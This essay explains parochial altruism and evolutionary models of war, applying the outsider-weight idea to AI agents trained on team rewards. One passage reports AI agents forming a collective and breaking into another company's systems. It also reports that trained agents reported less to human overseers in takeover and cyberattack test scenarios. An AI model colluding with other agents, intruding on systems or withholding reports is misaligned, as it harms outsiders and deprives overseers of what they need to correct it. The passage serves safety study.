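# Parochial altruism: cooperation within groups, hostility between them, and what team rewards teach AI agents

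## What parochial altruism means, and why it matters for agents rewarded as a team

Parochial altruism is costly help for one's own group combined with hostility toward members of other groups. The usual example is a soldier who risks death for his own side while trying to kill people on the other. Evolutionary theorists, economists and psychologists have studied it almost entirely in humans, but their work bears on the more general question of how good cooperation within a group affects those outside it. This question now applies to AI agents too, because several developers train groups of them together and reward the whole group for its joint result.

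Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, define altruism as benefiting fellow group members while reducing one's own reproductive success, whatever the motive. They define parochialism as hostility toward individuals outside one's own ethnic, racial or other group. A warrior who fights for glory is an altruist if fighting leaves him with fewer expected children than staying at home would. Either trait can occur without the other. Tolerant altruists make sacrifices for their group but are not hostile to outsiders, and parochial non-altruists are hostile to outsiders but do not make sacrifices for their group.

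Researchers call a person's own group the in-group and any other group an out-group. "Outsider" is a broader term for any non-member whom a group's actions affect, including people who belong to no rival group.

Writers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. The review *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* counts five different things as parochialism: avoiding people from other groups, trusting them less, favouring insiders, permitting harm, and in-group bias. Pisor and Ross, in *Parochial altruism*, complain that some writers use the term as a synonym for human intergroup relations in general. Much of the disagreement about how common parochial altruism is arises because authors have measured different behaviours.

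### Darwin's puzzle and the later name

The idea goes back to Darwin's *The Descent of Man* (1871). Darwin argued that when two tribes competed, the one with more courageous, sympathetic and faithful members, always ready to warn and defend each other, would conquer the other. But within a tribe, these qualities put a man at a disadvantage. The bravest men died in larger numbers, and a man who gave up his life rather than betray his comrades often left no children to inherit his character. This left the problem of how such men became numerous in any tribe to begin with.

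Darwin gave two partial answers: people learn that help tends to bring help in return, and they love praise and dread blame. He also argued that although a high standard of morality gives a man little or no advantage over others in his tribe, it gives the tribe an immense advantage over its rivals. Biologists call this kind of process group selection, in which a trait spreads because groups with more of it outcompete or replace others.

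Darwin assumed war between tribes and used it to explain loyalty. Choi and Bowles also tried to explain the wars, with a model in which altruism and hostility evolve together although neither would survive alone. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016), in *Parochial Altruism*, credit them with naming the hypothesis, but the phrase had appeared a year earlier in the title of a report on punishment experiments in Papua New Guinea, which Choi and Bowles cite as an example of the behaviour. Rusch and colleagues also use two nicknames common in the literature, "in-group love" and "out-group hate".

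### Favouritism, indifference and hostility

"Hate" is a strong word for much of what groups do to outsiders, and a little algebra helps to say when it applies. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, describe a person's preferences by the formula

u = x + α·xᵢ + γ·xₒ

Here x is the person's own payoff, xᵢ is the payoff of an in-group member, and xₒ is the payoff of an out-group member. The person gives weight α to an insider's gains and losses and weight γ to an outsider's, and favours the in-group whenever γ is smaller than α. Böhm and colleagues use the sign of γ to distinguish out-group love (positive), neglect (zero) and hate (negative). Any agent with an objective, human or not, can be described by γ, which we can call its "outsider weight".

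Suppose a resident of Mill Street can clear a street of snow in an hour, which saves the people who live there ninety minutes in total. She gives her own neighbours' time full weight (α = 1) and the time of people on the next street half weight (γ = 0.5). She clears Mill Street because the time saved there is worth ninety minutes to her, more than the sixty she spends. She doesn't clear the next street because the time saved there is worth only forty-five minutes to her. This is in-group favouritism that harms nobody.

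She can now dump the snow at the mouth of the next street, which would save her ten minutes compared with wheeling it to an empty field, but the people there would have to dig for an hour. At half weight, their hour counts as thirty minutes, so she goes to the field. If her outsider weight were zero, their hour would count for nothing and she would dump the snow on their street. She would be harming them out of indifference, since she would do it to save time whether or not anyone lived there.

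Hostility shows only when blocking the other street takes longer than using the field. Suppose the field is next door and blocking the street takes ten extra minutes. An indifferent resident uses the field, but a resident with an outsider weight of minus 0.5 values the neighbours' lost hour at thirty minutes of her own time, so she blocks the street.

One heap of snow in the wrong street is therefore weak evidence of her attitude towards the neighbours. If dumping it there is convenient, she might do it because she is hostile or indifferent to them, but she might also do it if she cared about them slightly. At a weight of 0.1, the neighbours' hour counts as six minutes, which is less than the ten she saves. To learn which attitude she has, an observer has to vary what she gains or loses by dumping the snow and see whether she continues when she no longer benefits.

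Withholding help and inflicting harm are also different acts, whatever attitude lies behind them. If the resident declines to clear the next street, its people are no worse off than if she had stayed home, but they are worse off if she dumps snow on them. In *Intuitive Participation in Aggressive Intergroup Conflict*, Böhm (2016) noticed that a common definition of parochial altruism, helping insiders while "not benefitting or even harming" outsiders, covers both acts. He proposed calling it weak parochial altruism when outsiders are only denied help and strong when they are harmed, and suggested that moving from one to the other might require specific conditions. The distinction is useful, but the same agent can do both. An agent with an outsider weight of exactly zero withholds help whenever helping has any downside and inflicts harm whenever harming has any benefit, so someone who had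 only seen it choose whether to help would call it harmless.

Böhm and colleagues asked 1,121 participants in five studies to divide money between themselves and an insider, and then between an insider and an outsider with nothing at stake for themselves. Of the 2,156 pairs of scores, 51% came from people who treated insider and outsider about alike. Another 43% were "weakly parochial", the milder of two grades of favouring insiders. The remaining 6% covered every other combination, including the strongly parochial. The samples ranged from German students to fans of rival football clubs, so the percentages describe only those participants. Still, open hostility was rare even in studies designed to look for it among rivals. Drawing on anthropology, Ross and Pisor (2025) similarly argue in *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism* that people can value outsiders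 positively, neutrally or negatively, and that most everyday contact between groups is tolerant.

### The public goods game and the minimal group

Cooperation inside a group has its own difficulty, which theorists study with the public goods game. Each player may pay a cost c to create a benefit worth b, which all n members of the group share equally. The game is a dilemma when

b > c > b/n

The left half means that a contribution creates more benefit than it costs, so the group gains. The right half means that the contributor's share of that benefit is smaller than the cost, so the contributor loses.

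With four players, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, each contribution returns 0.5 to every player. If all four contribute, each receives 2 and ends with 1 after subtracting the cost. If one holds back while the other three contribute, that player ends with 1.5 and the others with 0.5. Whatever the others do, a player ends with 0.5 more by not contributing, but if everyone reasons this way, they all end with nothing. In larger groups, a contributor gets back a smaller share of the benefit. Choi and Bowles use a group of 26 with a benefit of 0.02 and a cost of 0.01, so each contribution returns less than 8% of its cost to the contributor.

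An altruist in this game contributes anyway. The benefit goes only to the n members, and the condition for the dilemma involves nobody else, so a player's generosity in the game doesn't show how that player would treat an outsider. To study that, experimenters have to add a second group and let contributions affect it.

Researchers also have to decide what makes a group. Football fans bring memories, songs and old grievances to the laboratory, and any of these might explain how they behave. A minimal group has none of these, because the experimenter forms it with an arbitrary label, for example by telling participants after a coin toss that they are "blue" or "green". Members share no history and no interest, and often never meet. The social psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues made the technique famous in 1971, and it has served as a baseline ever since. If people treat fellow blues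 better than greens, the cause must be the label and whatever they expect of others who share it. The method is easy to apply to AI, since a developer can tell an agent that it belongs to a team without having trained it alongside teammates. A label and a history of training together may well have different effects.

### Reinforcement learning and team reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial, error and reward. The agent receives some information about its situation and takes an action. Its environment, which may be a game, a simulated office or a set of mathematics problems, then returns a number called the reward. An algorithm adjusts the agent to make actions that led to high rewards more likely and actions that led to low rewards less likely. After many repetitions, the agent has a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions. Developers choose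 the reward, but the policy results from these adjustments.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in one environment, where each agent's behavior changes the conditions under which the others learn. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the cooperative version, in which each agent sees only part of the situation but all receive the same team reward. This shared reward removes the dilemma of the public goods game. In the four-player example, a contribution costs the player 1 and produces 2 for the group, so it raises the group's total by 1 but lowers the contributor's own payoff by 0.5. An agent rewarded for the group's total therefore does best by contributing, even at its own expense. However, an idle agent receives the same reward as one that did the work. The problem of working out how much credit each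 agent deserves is called credit assignment.

Developers of language models now use such rewards to train teams that divide up long tasks. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to run as a small company, with a chief executive agent that hires up to eight specialists. They add up the rewards that all the agents earn on a task, compare the total with other attempts at the same task, and apply that one comparison to everything the agents wrote. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) presents a system in which a lead agent and its helpers do research together, and the only team reward is for a correct final answer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a mix of a reward for the task, a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty for slowness. On one programming benchmark with an eight-hour limit, 30% of the DeepSeek team's runs came close to a full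 score, compared with 20% for a single agent.

What is rewarded, what an agent learns from the reward, and what it then does in unfamiliar situations can all differ, and claims about team reward often confuse the three. In Avalon-M1 the reward depended mainly on task results, with small penalties for tool-use errors and for hiring too few agents. No part of it rewarded checking a colleague's work, yet the share of attempts containing a peer review rose from 40% to 67% during training, presumably because reviewed work scored better. Learnt habits can also carry over to new tasks. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, taught models to share information in one simple environment and then tested them on seven kinds of collaborative task that were not in their training.

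Zarov and colleagues ran tests of this last sort for safety, citing as one reason the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents formed a collective and broke into another company's systems. They put their trained agents into scenarios that let them seize control from humans, join a cyberattack or sign a doctored safety report. The agents almost always refused, at every stage of training. But their reporting to humans fell persistently in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, and dipped and then recovered in the safety report scenario. Because the human overseers are outside the team, this looks like withheld help on the scale above, with no sign of a wish to harm. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because it was never rewarded, though their experiments did not isolate the cause.

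### The two claims

One claim, about people, is that in-group cooperation and out-group hostility go together. It has a historical version, in which the two traits evolved together, and a psychological version, in which the people who give most to their own group are also the most ready to hurt other groups. Either version could be true without the other. Rusch and colleagues judged the evidence to be mixed, both on ancestral conditions and on present-day behaviour.

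The other claim is that team reward reproduces the package in AI agents. For this to hold in full, agents trained on a team's results would have to give something up to make outsiders worse off, as the hostile resident does with her extra ten minutes. Agents that merely disregard outsiders would be a weaker result. They could still do a great deal of damage, but the remedy would be different. Indifferent agents stop harming outsiders once the harm leaves the team with a net loss, while hostile agents continue until that net loss outweighs the value they put on the outsider's loss.

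## How war could make altruism and hostility evolve together

Choi and Bowles tried to explain altruism and war together with a computer simulation. There is more war when more of the simulated people are hostile and less when more are tolerant, and the wars help determine whose children make up the next generation.

When altruism and hostility are both common, each sustains the other. But the population also spends long periods in a peaceful state in which few people have either trait, and it occasionally switches between the two states.

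### The four types

Each person in the simulation inherits two genes. One makes the person altruistic (A) or non-altruistic (N), and the other makes them parochial (P) or tolerant (T). Parochials gain nothing from peaceful contact with other groups. *The Sharp End of Altruism* (Arrow, 2007), a commentary on the model, gives the four combinations nicknames.

| Type | Nickname | Helps the group | Trades with outsiders | Fights |
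|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist (PA) | generous warrior | yes | no | yes |
| Tolerant altruist (TA) | philanthropist | yes | yes | no |
| Parochial non-altruist (PN) | bully | no | no | no |
| Tolerant non-altruist (TN) | selfish trader | no | yes | no |

Only parochial altruists fight. The bullies are hostile enough to help start a conflict, but they won't risk death for the benefit of others.

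One gene therefore controls two kinds of sacrifice, sharing with the group in peacetime and risking death for it in war. Choi and Bowles assumed this link rather than deriving it. The link matters because if people who shared generously were no more willing than others to fight, victories in war would spread courage but not generosity.

The simulated world has 520 people in 20 groups of 26. Each group's 26 members belong to a single generation, so it corresponds to a real group of about 78 people of all ages, roughly a coalition of three foraging bands. Choi and Bowles chose these numbers, and most of the others, to resemble human life before about 7,000 years ago. Everyone starts as a tolerant non-altruist, and the program then runs for 50,000 generations (Choi and Bowles 2007, *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*).

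### What happens when two groups meet

In each generation, every group meets one other group. If T₁ and T₂ are the shares of tolerant people in the two groups, then

chance that the meeting is hostile = 1 − T₁ × T₂

The chance that a meeting between two groups stays peaceful is the chance that two people, one picked at random from each group, are both tolerant. If everyone in one group is parochial, the meeting is certain to be hostile, however tolerant the other group is.

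At a peaceful meeting, each tolerant person gains g = 0.001 from every tolerant person in the other group. A tolerant member of group 1 therefore gains g × n × T₂ in total, where n = 26 is the size of group 2 and T₂ is the fraction of its members who are tolerant. This gain represents trade, access to land that would otherwise lie empty as a buffer, and help in bad years. Parochials never receive it, and nobody receives it if the meeting is hostile.

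Most hostile meetings end in a stand-off. Whether they go further depends on the gap D between the shares of fighters, meaning parochial altruists, in the two groups:

D = |F₁ − F₂|

chance that hostility becomes war = D

chance that the stronger group wins = ½ + ½D

chance of a draw = ½ − ½D

Choi and Bowles justify the rule for war by pointing out that human groups, like other primate groups, avoid damaging fights with equally strong opponents. Under these rules, two groups made up only of warriors would always be hostile but never fight, and a weaker group can at best draw.

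In any war, each fighter on either side dies with probability 0.14. If the stronger group wins, each surviving member of the losing group, fighter or not, then dies with probability 2.5 × D. In a draw, only fighters die. After a victory, children of the winning group take the places of the dead on both sides, so some of these children settle on the losers' land.

### Sharing, children and migration

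The members of each group next play the public goods game, with c = 0.01 and b = 0.02. Only the altruists contribute, and each loses c by doing so. If a fraction A of the group are altruists, every member receives b × A. Tolerant members also receive any gains from trade.

A person's chance of becoming a parent equals his or her share of the group's total payoff. Each child takes each gene from either parent with equal probability, so the child of a warrior and a trader is equally likely to be any of the four types. Each child also has a 0.005 probability of receiving a random type instead, which produces two or three mutants per generation in the whole population. The parents then die. Finally, a quarter of each group moves to a common pool, and the program refills the groups from it at random.

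Most of these rules work against altruists. A group with many altruists has higher payoffs, but it still has only 26 places, so its members do not raise more children than those of a selfish group. It can spread only by conquering another group's land. Altruists can't seek each other out as partners, and mixing the parents' genes keeps separating altruism from parochialism. Choi and Bowles chose these rules so that the two traits would not end up together merely because the program linked them.

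### One encounter worked through

Suppose a hill group meets a river group. The hill group is 40% tolerant people, 50% parochial altruists and 10% bullies. The river group is 60% tolerant people, 30% parochial altruists and 10% bullies.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the meeting is hostile | 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.76 |
| Gap between the shares of fighters | 0.5 − 0.3 | 0.2 |
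| Chance that hostility becomes war | same as the gap | 0.2 |
| Chance that the meeting ends in war | 0.76 × 0.2 | 0.152 |
| Chance that the hill group wins a war | ½ + ½ × 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a draw | ½ − ½ × 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Death rate among the losers who survive the battle | 2.5 × 0.2 | 0.5 |

So the two groups trade about a quarter of the time, end up in a standoff about 60% of the time, and go to war about 15% of the time.

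If they fight and the hill group wins, it loses about two of its 13 fighters. The dead were all parochial, so the share of parochials in the hill group falls from 60% to 57%. The river group loses about one of its eight fighters and then half of everyone who is left, so around 14 of its 26 members die. Children of the hill group take their places, and because 57% of the hill group's survivors are parochial, the share of parochials on the river group's land rises from 40% to about 48%. Across both groups, the share rises from 50% to just over 52%.

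This gain is small given that it took a massacre, and a draw would have killed fighters for no gain. But a larger gap makes war more likely, victory more likely and defeat more deadly, so its effect grows much faster than the gap. An average hostile meeting kills 1.4% of the weaker group's non-fighters at a gap of 0.1, 6% at 0.2 and 28% at 0.4. A victory at a gap of 0.4 wipes out the losing group. A few lopsided wars can therefore spread the winners' genes more than many close ones.

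For the individual, both genes are expensive. An altruist gets back 1/26 of the benefit he creates, so his private cost is

c − b/n = 0.01 − 0.02/26 ≈ 0.0092

A parochial in the hill group misses out on 0.001 × 26 × 0.6 = 0.0156 if the meeting is peaceful. A parochial in the river group misses out on 0.0104, because the other side has fewer tolerant people to trade with. Since the meeting has a 24% chance of being peaceful, the average losses are about 0.0037 and 0.0025.

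War adds a much larger disadvantage. One extra fighter in the hill group raises its chance of winning from 60% to about 62%. Everyone in the group benefits, but only the extra fighter takes on the 14% risk of dying in the battle. Fighters also share in the benefits of victory, but Choi and Bowles found that the risk of death far outweighed their share. A parochial altruist could expect to have more children if he switched to another type, even though his group would then be more likely to lose. This is why Choi and Bowles count fighting as altruism.

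### Two lasting states

Choi and Bowles ran their simulation ten times from each of 100 starting mixtures of the genes, for 5,000 generations each time. The population tends to settle around one of two mixtures. In one, about 15% of people are altruists and about 15% are parochials. In the other, both shares are about 85%. Mixtures in between are unstable, so the population drifts towards one of these two.

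Near the 15% point, parochial altruists make up 4% of the population and 24% of meetings are hostile. Near the 85% point, they make up two-thirds of the population and three-quarters of meetings are hostile. (The formula gives 98% for groups that are exactly 15% tolerant, so the reported average presumably includes many generations some way from that point.)

Even in the warlike state, most encounters between groups do not lead to war, because nearly every group is full of warriors and evenly matched groups tend not to fight. War is most frequent when parochial altruists make up 40 to 70% of the population, because groups then differ most. Bownds (2007), in *Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, quotes Arrow's observation that war in 10 to 20% of encounters is enough to keep parochial altruism common. In the warlike state, war kills 3.6% of the population each generation, or about 19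 of the 520. Choi and Bowles compare this with an estimate more than three times as high for early humans. Researchers dispute such estimates, but the model would still work if the true figure were much lower.

The population seldom moves between the two states, but when it does, it moves quickly. A run of chance events, such as a few lucky victories or an unusual set of migrants, can push it past the unstable middle, and selection then moves it the rest of the way to the other state. A change from peace to war can take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Choi and Bowles suggest that groups of parochial altruists might therefore have spread quickly and displaced other groups, and that this could partly explain how humans got from Africa to Australia in 10,000 years or less. This is a guess that goes beyond the model, since the simulation has a fixed number of places for people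 to live and nobody can expand into empty land.

The long-run averages cover 50,000 generations, or 1.25 million years at 25 years per generation. That is about ten times as long as the late Pleistocene (about 125,000 to 10,000 years ago), the period the model is mainly meant to represent. We can use the averages to see which states the model's rules favour, but not to tell which state any real population was in.

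### Why each gene needs the other

In a population without altruists, parochials still cause hostile meetings, but no one fights, so no group takes another's land. The parochial gene then brings no benefit, and it declines because its carriers are excluded from trade when meetings are peaceful.

In a population without parochials, every meeting between groups is peaceful. Altruists lose 0.0092 each generation compared with their selfish neighbours, and their group's higher payoffs don't lead to more descendants, so the altruistic gene declines too.

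When both genes are common, parochial people lose almost nothing by missing out on trade. If every group is 85% tolerant, a tolerant person can expect to gain about 0.016 from trade each generation. If every group is 15% tolerant, the expected gain is about 0.0001, because peaceful meetings are rare and offer hardly anyone to trade with. A parochial person therefore gives up about 180 times less in the second case, which explains much of why mostly tolerant and mostly parochial populations are both stable.

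The disadvantage of being an altruist does not shrink in this way, and warriors also face the risk of battle. Their gene persists because of who fights whom. Since evenly matched groups avoid war, a group with many fighters mostly goes to war with groups that have fewer. It usually wins or draws, and when it wins, its children take over the land. A fighter's sacrifice benefits his group-mates, and in groups that win wars, unusually many of them are fighters too. Most of the people they displace are of other types. In the worked encounter, half of the winning group were parochial altruists, compared with 30% of the group they defeated.

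Traders benefit from a similar pattern in peacetime. Meetings are most likely to be peaceful when both groups are mostly tolerant, so the gains from trade go mainly to people in groups with many other traders. In both cases, the sorting comes from the rules about when groups trade and when they fight, not from people choosing to associate with their own kind.

### What strengthens and weakens the effect

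Parochial altruism depends on differences between groups, so anything that makes groups more alike weakens it. Choi and Bowles found that the share of parochial altruists and the number of war deaths both fall when groups are larger or more people migrate.

Group size matters because the makeup of smaller groups varies more by chance. If half the population are fighters and groups form at random, the share of fighters typically differs from one half by about ten percentage points in a group of 26 and about five in a group of 104. Larger groups therefore differ less from each other in their share of fighters, which leads to fewer wars and less bloody victories.

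Migration narrows the gap. When a quarter of each group is exchanged for random members of the population, a gap of 0.2 shrinks to 0.15 on average. The chance that a hostile meeting becomes a war then falls from 20% to 15%, and the death rate among the losers from 50% to 37.5%. If half of each group migrated, the gap would shrink to 0.1.

In the model, the more of the losing group the winners kill, the more places there are for the winners' children, and the more common parochial altruists become. Wars that killed only combatants would make parochial altruists less common, because everyone who died would be a parochial altruist and some of the children who replaced them would not be.

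Raising the death rate among fighters from a low level at first increases the share of people who die in war. But if the rate becomes very high, so few parochial altruists survive to fight that wars become rare. Plausible changes to how much people give up through ordinary altruism, and how much others benefit, make little difference.

Choi and Bowles also tried a version in which the winners kill fewer of the losers and have children with those who survive. This favours parochial altruism even more strongly, because the winning group's new parents are all fighters, whereas in the main version they are a random sample of the group's survivors. Readers can run such variations with the programs Bowles offers in *artificial history*.

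### Hostility or indifference?

The simulated people have fixed behaviours and no motives, so the model can't directly show whether they are hostile to outsiders or merely indifferent. But we can still work out which outsider weights would produce the same behaviour.

Fighting is consistent with either hostility or indifference toward outsiders. Victory gives the winners' children somewhere to live, so a person who cared a lot about insiders and not at all about outsiders might fight for that reason alone. The losers' deaths would be a means of getting their land.

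Refusing to trade is harder to explain by indifference, because a person who was indifferent to outsiders would take the gains from trade. In a peaceful meeting with the river group, a parochial from the hill group gives up 0.0156 by refusing. His refusal also costs each of the river group's tolerant members 0.001, and since there are 15.6 of them on average, their combined loss is also 0.0156. If he refused purely to hurt them, he would have to give their loss more weight than his own, which means an outsider weight below minus 1. By the standard of the previous section this is strong hostility, stronger than that of the resident who spent ten extra minutes blocking her neighbours' street. People might also refuse to trade because they fear strangers or expect them to cheat. Böhm and colleagues mention the model's definition of parochialism as one of its debatable details.

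The simulation also leaves out an obvious fifth type, an opportunist that trades with outsiders in peacetime and attacks them when its group is strong enough to win. Opportunists would gain from both trade and conquest. The simulation shows that hostile warriors can do better than traders, philanthropists and bullies. It doesn't show that a group must be hostile to outsiders to succeed at war, rather than well armed and indifferent to them.

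### What the model leaves open

Choi and Bowles write that there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist, or that genes of this kind could govern behaviour as complex as helping others and killing in war. They conclude only that if humans have an inherited disposition to warlike altruism, it could have evolved in this way. Rusch and colleagues describe the idea as logically consistent, provided that ancestral conflicts were frequent and brutal enough and had the right strategic structure.

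The model is equally compatible with an inherited disposition to be selfish and peaceful, since that state lasts too. It also doesn't imply that people today are stuck with what they inherited. Choi and Bowles think the model might help explain the punishment experiments in Papua New Guinea, but they add that it would have to include learning from peers and from adults other than parents before anyone could use it to draw conclusions about modern behaviour. Teaching, accidental exposure and other kinds of socialisation can easily redirect or override parochialism.

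According to Böhm and colleagues, most scholars now find the genetic reading of the model implausible, and critics have attacked the assumptions that Choi and Bowles used to fit it to prehistory. But the same mathematics can describe preferences that people acquire and that change within a lifetime or over a few generations. On this cultural reading, people who live through conflict should become both more altruistic towards their own group and more parochial.

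Böhm and colleagues looked for this pattern among the Nyangatom, a small society in Ethiopia that regularly has deadly conflicts with its neighbours. They compared 61 people living near a hostile border with 50 living several days' walk inside the territory. Near the border, 54% said they had been involved in violent conflict in the previous six months, compared with 16% in the interior. The people near the border were more altruistic towards other Nyangatom, as the model predicts, but they were no more parochial. Parochialism may have varied too little to show a difference, since 100 of the 111 participants fell into the same "weakly parochial" class.

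A second test, with 236 Americans, found the opposite. Each participant divided money in two settings, one involving the pair of groups they thought were most in conflict and the other involving the pair they thought were least in conflict. The pairs included Republicans and Democrats, Christians and Muslims, and meat-eaters and people who don't eat meat. Participants were slightly more parochial in the high-conflict setting, but no more altruistic. Neither study could assign people to war or peace at random, and they measured different kinds of conflict. The first looked at people living near a violent border, and the second at people's beliefs about which groups dislike each other. The studies give some support to each half of the prediction, but neither found both traits rising together.

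The American results also conflict with the model in a more basic way. In the model, a single gene makes a parochial agent hostile to every other group. But the same American could be more parochial towards one out-group than towards another, while remaining about as altruistic towards insiders.

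## Other evolutionary routes, and the evidence on early war

In Choi and Bowles's simulation, hostility was heritable and could be advantageous, because it started the wars that warriors won. Other theorists began from different assumptions. Some of their models produce groups that only favour their own members, and others produce groups that attack outsiders. Which kind a model produces depends mostly on whether attackers can gain anything.

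### Favouritism from coloured tags

Hammond and Axelrod (2006), in *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism*, simulated a world without war. Its agents live on a 50-by-50 grid. Each agent has one of four visible tags and two inherited rules. One rule determines whether it helps neighbours with the same tag, and the other whether it helps neighbours with different tags.

In each round, every agent meets the neighbours above, below and on either side of it. Each agent starts the round with a 12% chance of having a child. Helping a neighbour lowers the helper's chance by 1 percentage point and raises the neighbour's by 3. Children inherit their parent's colour and rules, apart from rare mutations, and settle in an empty cell next to the parent. Each agent then has a 10% chance of dying. After 2,000 rounds, most agents help only their own colour.

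| Type | Helps own colour | Helps other colours | Average share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | yes | no | 75% |
| Humanitarian | yes | yes | 15% |
| Selfish | no | no | 8% |
| Traitorous | no | yes | 2% |

The worst an agent can do to a stranger in this model is withhold help. Refusing saves the agent 0.01 and deprives the stranger of 0.03, so it makes sense for any agent that values a stranger's gains at less than a third of its own. The successful agents could be hostile, indifferent or even mildly benevolent towards strangers, so the model explains favouritism but has no bearing on aggression.

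Helping succeeds because children settle near their parents. An agent that exchanges help with all four neighbours has a 0.20 chance of having a child. A freeloader in the same cell has a 0.24 chance, but its children settle beside it and freeload too. Once it is surrounded by freeloaders, its chance falls to 0.12. Even without colours, about 80% of agents on the grid end up cooperating, compared with 3% when agents meet at random.

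Colour then becomes a good sign of kinship. In replications of the simulation, 89% of same-coloured neighbours were relatives, and 95% of neighbouring relatives had the same colour. An ethnocentric agent therefore gives most of its help to relatives and rarely refuses them. If 30% of children mutate to another colour, agents that help everyone overtake the ethnocentrics. If agents meet at random, 86% end up helping nobody and only 10% are ethnocentric.

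*The Geography of Ethnocentrism* reports that cooperation is higher when the groups are removed from the model, and that ethnocentrism depends on agents interacting mostly with close relatives. That limits what we can learn from the model about football fans or fellow citizens, who are mostly unrelated. The model still shows that favouritism can evolve without conflict between groups.

### Belligerence and bravery

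In *War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery*, Lehmann and Feldman (2008) modelled groups that have something to fight over. They divided warlike behaviour into two inherited traits. Belligerence makes a man's group more likely to attack another group, and bravery makes his group more likely to win. Both traits reduce the number of children he can expect to have.

Each group has N men and N women. In every generation, young people move to another group with probability m. The young men of each group then attack another group with probability a, and win with probability u. After a victory, the winners' young people compete for places in the conquered group and take a fraction x of them on average. This can benefit men by giving them more mates, or women by giving them more land on which to raise children. Either benefit is enough for both traits to evolve.

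For fairly large groups, Lehmann and Feldman show that belligerence spreads if

cost to each man ÷ increase in the chance of attack < 2ux(1 − m)[1 + k(1 − m)²] / (N[1 − (1 − m)²(1 − k)])

where k = 2aux(1 − x). The increase is the one that would result if every man in the group had the trait.

Suppose a group has 50 men and 50 women, and a tenth of the young people migrate. Groups attack in one generation out of five, win half the time and take half the places when they win. The right-hand side is then about 0.04. If belligerence raised the chance of attack by ten percentage points, it could spread as long as it reduced each man's expected number of children by less than about 0.4%.

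In the same example, bravery could spread at about four times that cost, because it helps in any battle, including defensive ones, whereas belligerence helps only if the group attacks and wins.

The fraction x matters most for hostility. If the winners take no places, x is zero, the right-hand side is zero, and belligerence can't spread if it reduces an individual's fitness at all. Larger groups and more migration also make it harder for belligerence to spread, as they do in the Choi and Bowles simulation.

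Lehmann and Feldman give kinship a larger role than Choi and Bowles, who suggested it was unimportant to their result. When most people stay where they were born, men fight alongside relatives, and relatives benefit from the places they win. If we set relatedness to zero in the example, the threshold falls from 0.04 to about 0.01, so some of the apparent sacrifice for the group is sacrifice for kin. Lehmann and Feldman add that if people learn the traits from each other instead of inheriting them, members of a group might stay similar enough for the traits to spread even in very large groups.

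A belligerent man in this model needn't dislike anyone. He attacks because his relatives gain land or mates, and the model includes no trade for him to refuse. An outsider weight of zero would be enough to produce the same behaviour. It would also be enough in one version that *The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery* (Lehmann, 2011) analyses, where the losers suffer because the winners take their resources and use them to grow their own group for a while.

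García and van den Bergh (2011), in *Evolution of parochial altruism by multilevel selection*, returned to studying altruism and hostility together, using simulations in which selection acts on individuals and groups at the same time. Their results confirmed and extended what Choi and Bowles had found, so the finding doesn't depend on one program. But the simulations don't show whether real groups met the conditions that the programs assume.

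### Attack and defence are different problems

Rusch (2013) argued in *Asymmetries in Altruistic Behavior During Violent Intergroup Conflict* that failure has different consequences for attackers and defenders, an important difference left out of many models, in which both sides face the same choice. Attackers can often go home after a failed raid, while defenders who fail may lose their own lives and those of their children. Rusch therefore expected willingness to make sacrifices in war to evolve more easily for defence than for attack.

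He looked for this pattern in detailed case records from twentieth-century wars. Soldiers seemed to act altruistically towards comrades more often when defending against an attack. He suggested that this reflects an evolved response to the dangers our ancestors faced. However, soldiers under attack have more comrades in danger to rescue, so the pattern could arise without any special disposition.

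Rusch later built a simulation that separated the two decisions, and altruism again evolved more readily for defence. The results changed substantially when he let groups avoid risky fights or deter each other. In some runs, the population settled into a stable state in which groups tolerated theft by their neighbours.

*The Evolutionary Psychology of War* (Lopez, 2017) reports two survey experiments with scenarios about offensive or defensive fighting. Participants' willingness to join, and their feelings about people who stayed out, depended heavily on which kind of fight it was. What people say about imaginary wars is weak evidence of what they would do in real ones, but it supports Rusch's view that one trait shouldn't have to explain both kinds of fighting.

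This matters for parochial altruism because the warriors in Choi and Bowles's model fight in any war, whoever started it. If people instead evolved to risk their lives when others attack their group, they would be altruists who kill outsiders, but they might have no wish to start a war. Heroism in battle is therefore not evidence of hostility unless we know who attacked whom.

### How often early humans fought

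War could have shaped human evolution only if it was common and deadly enough. Many authors assume it was. *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?*, for example, cites ethnographic research suggesting that war was a leading cause of death in foraging societies.

The best-known estimates come from Bowles (2009), *Did warfare among ancestral hunter-gatherers affect the evolution of human social behaviors?*, which uses data from archaeological sites and studies of recent foragers. In the eight recent societies, war caused about 14% of deaths on average, ranging from 4% among the Anbara of northern Australia to 30% among the Ache of Paraguay. That average is well above the rate in the Choi and Bowles simulation, even in its warlike state.

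The anthropologist Douglas Fry objects that some of these deaths are weak evidence about war between foragers. Most of the people who killed the Ache, for instance, were Paraguayan settlers. In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands and Implications for the Origins of War*, Fry and Söderberg (2013) made their own count of killings in 21 mobile forager societies, whose way of life they considered closest to that of early humans. They found 148 lethal events. In more than half, one person acted alone. Almost two-thirds resulted from accidents, family disputes, executions within the group or personal motives such as rivalry over a woman. Fry and Söderberg classed most of the events as homicides and a minority as war.

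The two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to, because Bowles counted deaths and Fry and Söderberg counted events. War can be rare and still kill many people. For example, if nine murders kill one person each and one raid kills nine people, murders make up 90 percent of the events but only half of the deaths.

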